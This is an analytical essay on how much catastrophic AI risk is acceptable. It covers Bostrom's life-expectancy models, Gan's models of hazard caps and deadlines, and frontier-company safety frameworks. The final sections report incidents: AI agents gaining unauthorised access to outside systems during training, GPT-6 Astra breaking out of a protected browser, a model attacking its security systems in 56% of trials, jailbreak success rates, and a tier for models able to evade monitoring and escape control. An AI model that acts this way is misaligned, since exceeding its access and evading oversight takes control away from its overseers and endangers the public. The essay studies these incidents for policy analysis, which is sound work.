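With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the planner should stop when v reaches 10. Suppose v starts at 6. It rises as people get richer, because additional consumption benefits them less and they would lose more by dying.

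If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, v takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people consume 55 times as much as at the start, and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If the AI is equally dangerous but every doubling adds only half as much as the one before, v reaches 10 after about 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 4%.

Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk in Jones's model rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality. People who already consume plenty may gain little from consuming more, but they can still value a longer life.

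### Where Bostrom's 97% comes from

Bostrom measures the benefits and the risk in years of life. Worldwide life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he rounds the average remaining life expectancy to 40 years. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

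Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if:

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

In reply to a critic, Bostrom wrote that saying this calculation makes a 97% risk "acceptable" would risk being highly misleading. The figure is the break-even point in his simplest model, the level of risk at which launching now and never launching give the same life expectancy. He also says in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

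The break-even risk depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It also depends on how much people discount the future. If they value each year of life 3% less than the year before it, his formulas give a break-even risk of about 44%, even with the full 1,400 years.

The simplest model also treats 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom acknowledges that most people probably don't think this way. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately.

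### How long should people wait?

In Bostrom's next model, people can delay the launch while safety research lowers the risk. Let P be the current risk of catastrophe and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 the yearly death rate after a successful launch.

A year's delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by about r · P. But a share m₀ of people die during that year, and with probability 1 − P they would have survived the launch and benefited. The survivors also gain a year of ordinary life, worth only m₁ when measured against a life of 1,400 years. The gain and the loss balance when:

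r · P = m₀(1 − P) − m₁

Solving for P gives the risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile:

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The table applies this rule. Where the starting risk is already at or below the second column, it is best to launch immediately.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
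|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 21 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | none | 7.3 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

When the risk starts at 50%, waiting makes little sense if research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if research works very quickly. The longest delays come at research speeds in between. Under the formula, the tolerated risk is also lower when research works faster, because each year of waiting then reduces the risk more.

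Bostrom tests several changes to these assumptions. A discount rate of 3% favours waiting. With a starting risk of 50% and yearly progress of 5%, it raises the best delay from 8.8 years to about 15 and lowers the risk at launch from 32% to 23%. Aversion to risk also favours waiting, while the prospect of a much better life after launch generally favours launching sooner. If doctors could greatly slow ageing without superintelligence, people could wait much longer for it.

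He also expects safety research to progress fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it directly. In many versions of the model, it is therefore best to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it.

The model simplifies by assuming a constant death rate of 1/40 a year, so 2.5% of people die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The model therefore overstates the deaths during a one-year delay about threefold. The error shrinks over a long delay, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older.

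In a later version, Bostrom adds safety tests, each of which a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. If work on the system stopped, five passes in a row would be only 1.8 times as likely from the safer system, which is weak evidence. Launching can still be best, because the decision depends on the expected risk and doesn't require anyone to demonstrate an upper bound. Under this approach, a failure to verify safety can't create a ceiling by itself. A permanent halt would occur only if the estimated risk stayed too high for launching ever to be better than waiting.

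### Converting the figures to common units

These risk limits are hard to compare because some apply to a year, some to a month and some to a single event. The table converts them and includes the aviation limit for comparison. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts the aviation limit to one catastrophic failure per 114,155 aircraft-years, assuming the aircraft flies continuously.

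| Figure | Harm | As stated | Chance over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Existential catastrophe | Zero | Zero |
| Russell | Human extinction | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million a year | The same |
| Aviation, one aircraft always in flight | Catastrophe from one type of failure | 10^-9 per flight hour | About 1 in 114,000 |
| AI Futures Project, one company | AI takeover | 1% a month | 11% |
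| AI Futures Project, three companies | AI takeover | 1% a month each | 30% |
| Bostrom, with 5% safety progress a year | Everyone dies at launch | 32%, once | 32% in the launch year |

The AI Futures Project's cap allows roughly 30 million to 300 million times as much risk per year as Russell's limit. Much of the gap exists because Russell's limit is based on what would be acceptable, while the project's cap is based on what one government could achieve in a race.

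Simply adding up the three companies' monthly risks would overstate the yearly total, giving 36% instead of 30%.

The aviation figure of 10^-9 per flight hour is easier to misuse. At that limit, one aircraft in constant flight would have about a 10^-5 chance per year of a catastrophe from each type of failure. But if the world's 100,000 daily flights last two hours on average, they add up to 73 million flight hours a year, and a given type of failure would have about a 7% chance of causing at least one catastrophe each year. If a million copies of an AI ran continuously and each had a 10^-9 chance per hour of causing a separate catastrophe, we would expect almost nine catastrophes a year. A limit "as strict as aviation's" could therefore be very strict or far too loose, depending on the total number of hours the systems run.

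How long the risk lasts matters too. Under Russell's looser limit, the total risk would take about a million years to reach 1%. The AI Futures Project's example adds up to about 42% in 18 months, but the project doesn't suggest running that risk indefinitely. Bostrom's 32% is a one-time risk, and he assumes that AI adds no further danger after a successful launch. If some danger remained, the benefits would be smaller, so the best level of risk to accept would be lower.

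AI takeover and human extinction are also different harms. A takeover could leave many people alive, and Bostrom considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. A 1% limit on the risk of takeover is therefore stricter than a 1% limit on the risk of extinction, unless every takeover ends in extinction.

### Do future generations count?

Converting the units doesn't settle the moral disagreements. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves other perspectives for later work, but Häggström still holds him responsible for choosing which calculation to publish first, because politicians might act on it.

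Counting future generations can greatly change the answer. If humanity could last another million years, a one-year delay would lose only about a millionth of that future, so waiting would be worthwhile whenever it lowered the extinction risk by more than about one in a million. Bostrom made this argument in 2003, concluding that even a very long delay could be best.

Other dangers would still limit how long it is worth waiting. Suppose they carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would remove them. If safety research removes 5% of the remaining AI risk each year, it is best to launch when that risk reaches about 2%. For people alive today, the corresponding figure in Bostrom's model was 32%. Even a tolerance of 2% is millions of times looser than Russell's.

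In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom says that the risk x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A critic pointed out that a plan certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years would then have the same life expectancy as a plan with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The critic considered the first plan horrifying and the second even worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

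Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random group may be morally different from allowing technology to develop, even if the expected outcomes are equal. He also noted that in the first plan everyone has the same chance beforehand, but people end up with lives of very different lengths. These distinctions are reasonable, but they also show that we can't judge which risks are acceptable by life expectancy alone, and they don't address the concern about future generations.

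### Can anything justify a risk of extinction?

Some people reject this kind of trade altogether. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of "red lines" for AI partly to arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. An absolute constraint forbids an action whatever its benefits, as the ban on torture does.

Such a rule is harder to apply to small probabilities. If no benefit can justify any chance of extinction, the rule might forbid both building superintelligence and refusing to build it, since either choice could lead to extinction. Defenders can avoid this by prohibiting only risks above a certain level, but then they have to specify that level. They could also distinguish between causing a danger and failing to prevent one, which would place a heavier burden on the people building AI.

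Russell has compared the AI race to Russian roulette, as Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. Bostrom rejects that comparison and instead uses the analogy of risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Unlike someone who refuses to play Russian roulette, a patient who refuses surgery may die from the disease.

In a different example, from Häggström (2025), *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, a taxi driver asks a passenger travelling with two close relatives whether to jump a rising bridge. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger should obviously refuse, but this doesn't tell us what to do when the benefit could be centuries of life. The example is more useful for thinking about permission, because the driver asks before taking the risk.

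### What happens without superintelligence?

Bostrom's surgery comparison depends on what would happen if nobody built superintelligence. He counts deaths from disease and ageing, and the danger from other technologies. A limit on AI risk alone leaves these out. If other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, rejecting a safe superintelligence that could remove them might increase the total risk.

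But only benefits that people couldn't get more safely can justify taking a risk. If less capable AI could help cure most diseases, delaying superintelligence would cause fewer deaths. Bostrom accepts this. He suggests that if researchers were confident of reducing age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer superintelligence.

Häggström's objection about preferences would still apply. Bostrom mostly calculates what would be good for people, which may differ from what they want. Häggström guesses that most people would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He gives no survey evidence, but if he is right, imposing a large risk on people for their own good would be paternalistic.

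He also points out that launching immediately can be the best option in Bostrom's calculations even with a 95% risk. In the basic timing model, this happens only if safety research removes less than about 0.06% of the remaining risk each year. For someone who objects to gambling with everyone's life at those odds, slow progress in safety research would hardly be a reason to launch.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone else?

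Bostrom's comparison with surgery has a consent problem even if his numbers are right. A patient chooses surgery for themselves, but a company that launches superintelligence chooses for everyone. Russell asks who has the right to risk human extinction "without asking us".

Häggström says requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, which even he thinks might be too much. He instead asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. This would still expose the minority to a danger they had rejected, and neither young children nor future generations could give informed consent.

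A ban would also leave some people worse off without their agreement. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. An 85-year-old might reasonably accept a risk that would be foolish for a healthy child. But many older people care about their grandchildren, so we can't infer how they would vote from their own life expectancy.

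*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on who should set the limits. The researchers invited 379 experts to take part in autumn 2024, and 166 did. Participants rated statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
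| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts generally wanted several groups to help set thresholds. They were less sure whether thresholds should be numerical, with about 32% neither agreeing nor disagreeing. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, one person objected that nobody knows, or can agree on, how to determine the probability of harm.

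Schuett and colleagues caution that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable. Their sample was also far from representative of the people who would bear the risk. Most invitees belonged to a network of AI policy experts, and 31% of those who gave their location lived in the United States. The survey covered who should set thresholds and how, but not what probability of extinction would be acceptable.

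Khlaaf and West argue that because society has not agreed on how much risk from AI to tolerate, technologists have been able to promote their own unverifiable thresholds. A regulator could at least require assessors to publish their estimates and keep them separate from the decision about how much risk to accept, because an assessor who estimates a 2% chance of extinction has no special authority to decide that 2% is acceptable.

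## What does a stricter standard cost in time?

If safety research keeps making later systems safer, a stricter standard only means a longer wait. Gan (2026) calculates the extra wait in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, using a model in which AI companies divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and building more capable systems. The standard is a cap on the hazard rate, like the AI Futures Project's example of 1% a month for each company.

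Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and the paper is a recent preprint. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and says he checked all the output himself.

### How the model works

The model covers the same period as the AI Futures Project's example, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. In the model, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

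Danger comes from two sources. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, which builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan compares them to mountaineering, where each day at altitude and each stretch of climbing is dangerous.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies both hazards by e^(−S). Adding about 0.69 to S therefore halves the hazard of every system from then on, including systems not yet built.

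| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| F | Capability, from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end | |
| T | Months until F reaches 1 | 18 at full speed |
| h(F) | State hazard per month at capability F, before any safety knowledge | 0.00235 at F = 0, 2.82 at F = 1 |
| c | Highest hazard per month that the standard permits | 0.0492 |
| σ | Knowledge gained in a month when safety research gets its usual 5% of computing power | 0.0861 |
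| y | How many times faster research goes with all the computing power | 2.74 |
| a | Actual productivity of safety research, as a multiple of the assumed value | 1 |

A hazard rate can be above 1 because it is not a probability. At 2.82 a month, the chance of a catastrophe within one month is about 94%.

The cap of 0.0492 applies to three companies together, or about 1.6% a month each. Gan chose it so that companies that slowed down just enough to stay under it would finish exactly a year late. He did not base it on a view about how much risk is acceptable.

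### The minimum time

The formula for the minimum time follows in three steps:

1. The final system has to meet the cap. Its hazard is at least h(1) · e^(−S), so S must reach at least ln[h(1)/c].
2. Even with all the computing power, research adds at most aσy to S each month. After T months, S is at most aσyT.
3. Putting these together gives T ≥ ln[h(1)/c] / (aσy).

In the scenario, the final system's unprotected hazard is about 57 times the cap. Reducing it to the cap takes about 5.8 halvings. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months.

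A stricter standard would add time, even though development already takes 18 months. The calculation assumes that safety research gets all the computing power, which leaves none for building the final system. If a company developed the system at full speed and gave safety research the usual 5% of its computing power, it would gain only 1.55 of the 4.05 units of knowledge it needs.

Because the time required depends on the logarithm of the cap, making the cap ten times stricter adds ln(10)/(aσy), or about 10 months at the assumed productivity, however strict the cap was before. The next table applies the formula to caps and productivities that Gan doesn't report.

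| Cap on hazard per month | Minimum time if a = 1 | Minimum time if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.92% (the scenario) | 17 months | 34 months |
| 0.492% | 27 months | 54 months |
| 0.0492% | 37 months | 73 months |
| Zero | never | never |

As with the floor of zero in the first section, only a demand for zero hazard creates an absolute barrier. Large differences between people's standards also become much smaller when converted into research time. Stuart Russell's limit is roughly 30 million to 300 million times stricter than the AI Futures Project's cap, but by the same arithmetic, closing that gap would take only six to seven years of research. We shouldn't put much weight on the exact figure, because it assumes that research keeps halving the hazard at the same pace for years.

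A cap as strict as 0.0492% would also forbid the first system in the period, which has a hazard of 0.235% a month before any of the new research. The developer would have to switch that system off during the research or do the research before building it, and the model covers neither option.

### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of losing control of AI. Gan gets his figure from the AI Futures Project's example, in which regulation cuts the risk from 75% to about 40%. He assumes the regulation works like a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual pace. For 12 months of research to have that effect, each month has to remove about 8.3% of all later hazard.

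The model's figure for the productivity of safety research is therefore a guess about regulation, converted into other units. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard alignment will be, and offers its numbers only as an example. Gan likewise says his scenario shows what those judgments imply and isn't an estimate.

The minimum time depends only logarithmically on how dangerous the final system is and how strict the cap is, so it is less sensitive to them than to research productivity. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk and the cap stayed at 4.92%, the minimum time would fall from 17.2 months to about 10.5. If research were half as productive as Gan assumes, every time in the table would double.

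### How a deadline brings the barrier back

Gan's regulator also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, a limit that stands in for competition from a rival country. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from learning from American models and methods.

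With a deadline, we can turn the formula round and ask which caps are still possible:

c ≥ h(1) · e^(−aσyT)

Gan derives this condition but reports few values, so the figures below are again calculated from his inputs. T is the 18 months of full-speed development plus the allowed delay.

| Delay allowed | Lowest possible cap if a = 1 | Lowest possible cap if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% a month | 34% a month |
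| 6 months | 1.0% a month | 17% a month |
| 12 months | 0.24% a month | 8.2% a month |

With a 12-month limit, no cap below about 0.24% a month can be met, even at the assumed productivity. A regulator's cap of 0.1% would therefore be impossible to meet in time, although a longer wait would make the final system safe enough. If a Chinese company could catch up in around six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the lowest possible cap would rise to about 1%.

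The right-hand column shows a harder problem for a regulator, who has to write the rules before knowing how productive safety research will be. The regulator can guarantee both the cap and the deadline only by ruling out any productivity too low to meet them. For the scenario's cap of 4.92%, that is anything below 0.57 of the assumed value. If productivity could be arbitrarily low, the regulator couldn't guarantee any fixed cap below 2.82, the final system's unprotected hazard, not even one that allowed a 90% chance of catastrophe in the final month.

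The standard therefore requires evidence about safety research as well as AI systems. A regulator would need something like a demonstrable bound on the productivity of safety research, and current evidence doesn't provide one.

Enforcing the cap and letting the deadline slip can also increase the total risk. Gan simulated a rule that slows development whenever the hazard reaches the cap. When research was only a quarter as productive as assumed, the rule delayed development by 52 months and raised the total risk from 75% to 95%, because people were exposed to a lower monthly hazard for much longer. A monthly cap only weakly limits the total risk in any case, since 30 months at 4.92% would give a 77% chance of catastrophe.

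### Learning first, building later

The minimum time is only a lower limit, so Gan also looks for a plan that would work. In his "learn-then-replay" policy, companies put all their computing power into safety research for 12 months and then follow the original development schedule a year late.

The plan relies on computing power doubling every six months. After a year, a company has four times as much, so it can repeat its original research with 12.5% of the total instead of 50%. The other 87.5% can go to safety research, which then runs almost as fast as it did during the pause.

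This policy stays within the cap and meets the deadline if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. At exactly 0.69, the total risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% for full-speed development in the fitted scenario. If the assumed productivity is right, the risk is 2%. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither find a policy that works nor show that none exists.

Under a stricter standard, customers get no services for 30 months. They lose all of the value the services would have provided over the first two years, but only 13% of the value over five years, because computing power and quality keep growing and most of the value comes in the later years.

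Better evidence about safety research reduces what customers lose under the policy. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed level, 7.5 months of learning are enough, and customers can keep about 39% of the computing power afterwards. They then lose only 4.1% over five years. But this version leaves an 8% risk even at the assumed productivity, because it includes only as much research as the cap requires.

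Several conditions have to hold:

- The starting system must already meet the cap, since there is no new safety knowledge on the first day.
- Research on early systems must also protect later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, the plan needs a productivity of 1.07 times the assumed value.
- Companies must follow the rules, and an inspector must be able to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable.
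- The danger must end when the final system arrives, for instance because it helps to keep its successors safe.

The condition about early knowledge seems especially doubtful. A method for detecting deception in today's models could easily fail on a model that has a different design or recognises the test. When Gan assumes that half the knowledge is lost and that research becomes three times as productive with stronger systems, the best time for a 12-month pause moves from the start to month 9. But under a strict cap, companies may not be able to wait that long, because their systems could exceed it before the pause begins.

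Developers can also reduce risk without delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a company takes computing power from customers and leaves its development schedule unchanged. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of services during the 18 months, the risk falls from 75% to 51%. Learn-then-replay reduces risk much more, but this approach gives rivals no extra time.

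### Why competing companies wait less

So far the companies have followed the regulator's plan. In another companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three companies choose their own speed. Each keeps 5% of its computing power for safety and wants to win a commercial prize by finishing early.

| Who sets the pace | Time taken | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
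| Each company for itself | 18 months | 75% |
| One common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| One common rule, no deadline | 69 months | 6% |

A company that slows down bears the burden of its delay but gets only part of the benefit. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies, yet each counts only the harm to its own business. Slowing down also helps a company's rivals win. In Gan's example, finishing a year ahead of a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival by 2.5. As a result, the safety gain from one more month of delay has to be 33 times larger to persuade a racing company than to justify a common rule. When one company slows down on its own, its rivals slow down less, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

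Gan assumed the 18-month pace and then chose how strongly the contest rewards speed so that companies in the model would pick that pace. The model therefore doesn't independently predict how fast companies will race, and its result is more useful for comparing rules than for forecasting.

The 47% in the table also shows that delay alone isn't enough. Learn-then-replay takes the same 30 months but leaves a 2% risk at the same productivity. The difference is that companies in the racing model never spend more than 5% of their computing power on safety.

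An agreement between countries could extend the deadline. The AI Futures Project thinks such agreements might add years or even decades, compared with about a year if the United States acted alone. With five extra years, the final system's cap under the formula could be as low as about 1 in 34 million a month.

But an agreement may get harder to maintain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause. A country that secretly broke the agreement would therefore catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving others less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last until about month 19. The AI Futures Project worries that if an agreement collapsed, companies could use all the idle computing power at once and advance extremely quickly.

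### When is waiting worth it?

Gan cites a simpler 2021 model by Damon Binder that, unlike a cap, accounts for what happens in the rest of the world during the wait. In the model, humanity can launch a superintelligence at any time. If the launch goes well, it removes all other threats, and if it goes badly, everyone dies. P is the current chance that it goes badly, r is the rate at which research reduces P, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes.

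Waiting a year reduces the chance of a bad launch by about r · P. But there is a chance δ that humanity doesn't survive the year, and this wastes a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − P. It is worth waiting as long as:

r · P > δ(1 − P)

The best time to launch is when the two sides are equal, which gives P = δ/(δ + r). With δ at 0.1% and r at 5%, P is about 2%, the figure in the last section for a society that counts future generations. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, P is about 1%.

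Under this rule, the acceptable risk depends on how fast research progresses and how dangerous waiting is, so it doesn't have to be set in advance. A permanent halt is never the best choice if the other dangers persist, because humanity would eventually die out anyway. If a launch today had a 50% chance of success and other dangers stayed at 0.1% a year, even perfect safety wouldn't justify waiting more than about 690 years.

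The rule can also lead different people to launch at different times. A government that feared a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war would launch at a risk of about 9% if it cared only about its own survival. Sharing a new safety technique could then do harm. If the technique lowered the risk to 5%, the government might launch at once, whereas without it a more patient project would have launched later, at a risk of 1%.

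Gan has a similar condition for pausing, but in his model the danger of waiting comes from AI that already exists. A short pause is worthwhile if the new knowledge removes more future hazard than the current system adds during the pause. At the start of the full-speed schedule, a month's pause at the usual research pace reduces the total hazard of 1.386 by 0.117. From about month 16, pausing increases the total hazard, because the current system is already very dangerous and little of the schedule remains for new knowledge to make safer. This assumes that the danger ends with the final system. If the danger continues, a late pause can still reduce the total hazard.

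### If some of the hazard can't be removed

Gan's formula assumes that safety research can reduce the hazard to any level above zero. Suppose instead that a hazard of f a month remains whatever anyone does. The final system's hazard is then at least f + (h(1) − f) · e^(−S), and the minimum time becomes:

T ≥ ln[(h(1) − f) / (c − f)] / (aσy)

This works only if c is greater than f. As c approaches f, the time grows without limit, and if c is at or below f, the cap can never be met.

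For example, if f is 0.4% a month, the minimum time for the scenario's cap of 4.92% rises only from 17.2 months to 17.5. For a cap of 0.492%, it rises from 27 months to 34. A cap of 0.4% or less becomes impossible to meet.

A barrier can also appear because research runs out of good ideas. If research productivity halved every two years, meeting the scenario's cap would take about 24 months instead of 17, and meeting a cap ten times stricter would take 52 months instead of 27. A cap a hundred times stricter would never be met, because it requires reducing the hazard about 5,700-fold, and all future research could reduce it only about 3,500-fold.

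The model also assumes that assessors can measure the hazard accurately. In practice, a regulator would have to apply the cap to the upper bound that the evidence supports. If that bound were 100 times the true hazard, meeting the same cap would take about 20 more months of research at the assumed productivity. The cap could still be met eventually, as long as the bound kept falling with the hazard. But if an assurance floor held the bound at 1% a month, no cap below that could be met.

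## Which standards do AI developers and governments apply now?

At the end of 2026, AI companies mostly decide whether to proceed with a system based on what it can do and whether its safeguards seem strong enough. Their main rules don't set a maximum probability of catastrophe or a confidence level. Governments have begun to define the harm in law, but they largely let the companies choose the tolerance τ.

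### What the rules leave open

California and New York require companies to reduce the risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and European rules, uses a similar definition of harm. None of these texts sets a maximum probability for such an event.

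| Kind of rule | Example | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels | Which abilities call for stronger safeguards | How much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place |
| "Cannot rule out" trigger | OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 | Who carries the burden of proof about abilities | How strong the evidence must be |
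| Marginal risk | OpenAI's clause on rivals' models | What to compare the model with | How much total risk is acceptable |
| Verbal rating | "Low", "acceptable", "sufficiently minimized" | How to describe the result | What the words mean as a probability |
| Safety case | OpenAI's guidelines for training | The form of the argument | How small a risk the argument must establish |

Capability thresholds are the most common of these standards. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR review that found them in nine of 12 companies' policies, and conditions for halting development in eight. The thresholds can differ widely even for one type of harm. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes how much extra harm it could cause, so a model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic has had no cyber threshold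 since it dropped the category from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but it still tests for cyber abilities.

A threshold only determines when a company adds safeguards. The company then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the rules describe acceptable risk in words, not numbers. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of several kinds of harm, allows for "safety margins" and reaches a "holistic judgment". It publishes no risk limit, so outsiders cannot tell how wide its margin is. A rating such as "low" is just as vague without a probability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, but "unacceptable" still has to be defined.

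OpenAI's top tier for loss of control describes a model so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. A clean monitoring record therefore wouldn't justify approving such a model. The company would need other evidence, for instance that the model could do little damage even if it tried. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

### How a "cannot rule out" rule works

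A company can apply a capability threshold by adding safeguards once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, or by adding them unless tests show that it doesn't. When the evidence is inconclusive, only the second rule requires new safeguards.

OpenAI applied the second rule to GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early results were too strong to rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

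By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer running the browser. If the company had waited for proof, Astra would have spent another 25 days under weaker controls.

OpenAI can still release a model that reaches the Critical level. It released Astra two days later because it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group assesses the remaining risk and advises OpenAI's leaders, so the people who carry the burden of proof and the people who judge whether they have met it work for the same company.

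OpenAI couldn't also apply "cannot rule out" to the harm, because that would set the tolerance at zero and block every dangerous model. Without a stated tolerance, the decision depends on judgement.

Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in published tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker with an 8.5% chance of success on each attempt would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. OpenAI therefore adds separate detectors, watches for suspicious accounts and restricts access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, but it gives no combined failure rate for these safeguards.

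Another test gave models a very hard or impossible task and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of trials and Astra in none. Even 300 trials without an attempt would rule out only attempt rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence.

### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which defines its High and Critical levels. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model above "medium risk".

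A reasonable argument for the change is that withholding a model may protect nobody if criminals can already use a rival's equally capable model to design a weapon. OpenAI also attached conditions that require it to confirm what the rival has done, announce any change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

But comparing each new model with what is already available lets the total risk rise. Suppose existing models create a 2% yearly chance of some disaster and each new model may add up to 0.5 percentage points. After four releases the total could be 4%, although no company has broken the rule. If 4% then becomes the baseline, the next company can add to it. OpenAI's conditions would require each company to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's, but those safeguards could still get weaker over time.

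Anterola and colleagues warn of this kind of race to the bottom. If one company adopts a weaker or less verifiable trigger, its competitors face pressure to match it. Anterola and colleagues also point out that under OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, the company's assessment depends on what other companies do.

The argument for marginal risk also works better for misuse than for loss of control. An attacker may need only one capable model, so a second might add little danger. But if two companies each run a system with an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

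A fixed baseline would prevent some of the drift, because a rival's new release doesn't change it. Google DeepMind uses one for cyber harm, which it compares with a world without generative AI. OpenAI uses one in one of its tiers for biological and chemical weapons, which compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021.

Anthropic also made one of its commitments depend on competitors. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, removed a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A lasting failure to make a system safe enough could have stopped Anthropic permanently under the old pledge, but now might stop it only while its rivals are well behind.

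### What the 2026 pauses tested

OpenAI twice paused training in 2026 after its AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems during training and testing.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on the latest models intended for release. The company held back its largest planned run for longer. The first pause began in the summer and exposed gaps in isolation and monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so it didn't monitor every training run in which models used tools.

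During the pause, OpenAI tightened isolation, extended monitoring and began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false, so the burden of proof is on those who want to continue.

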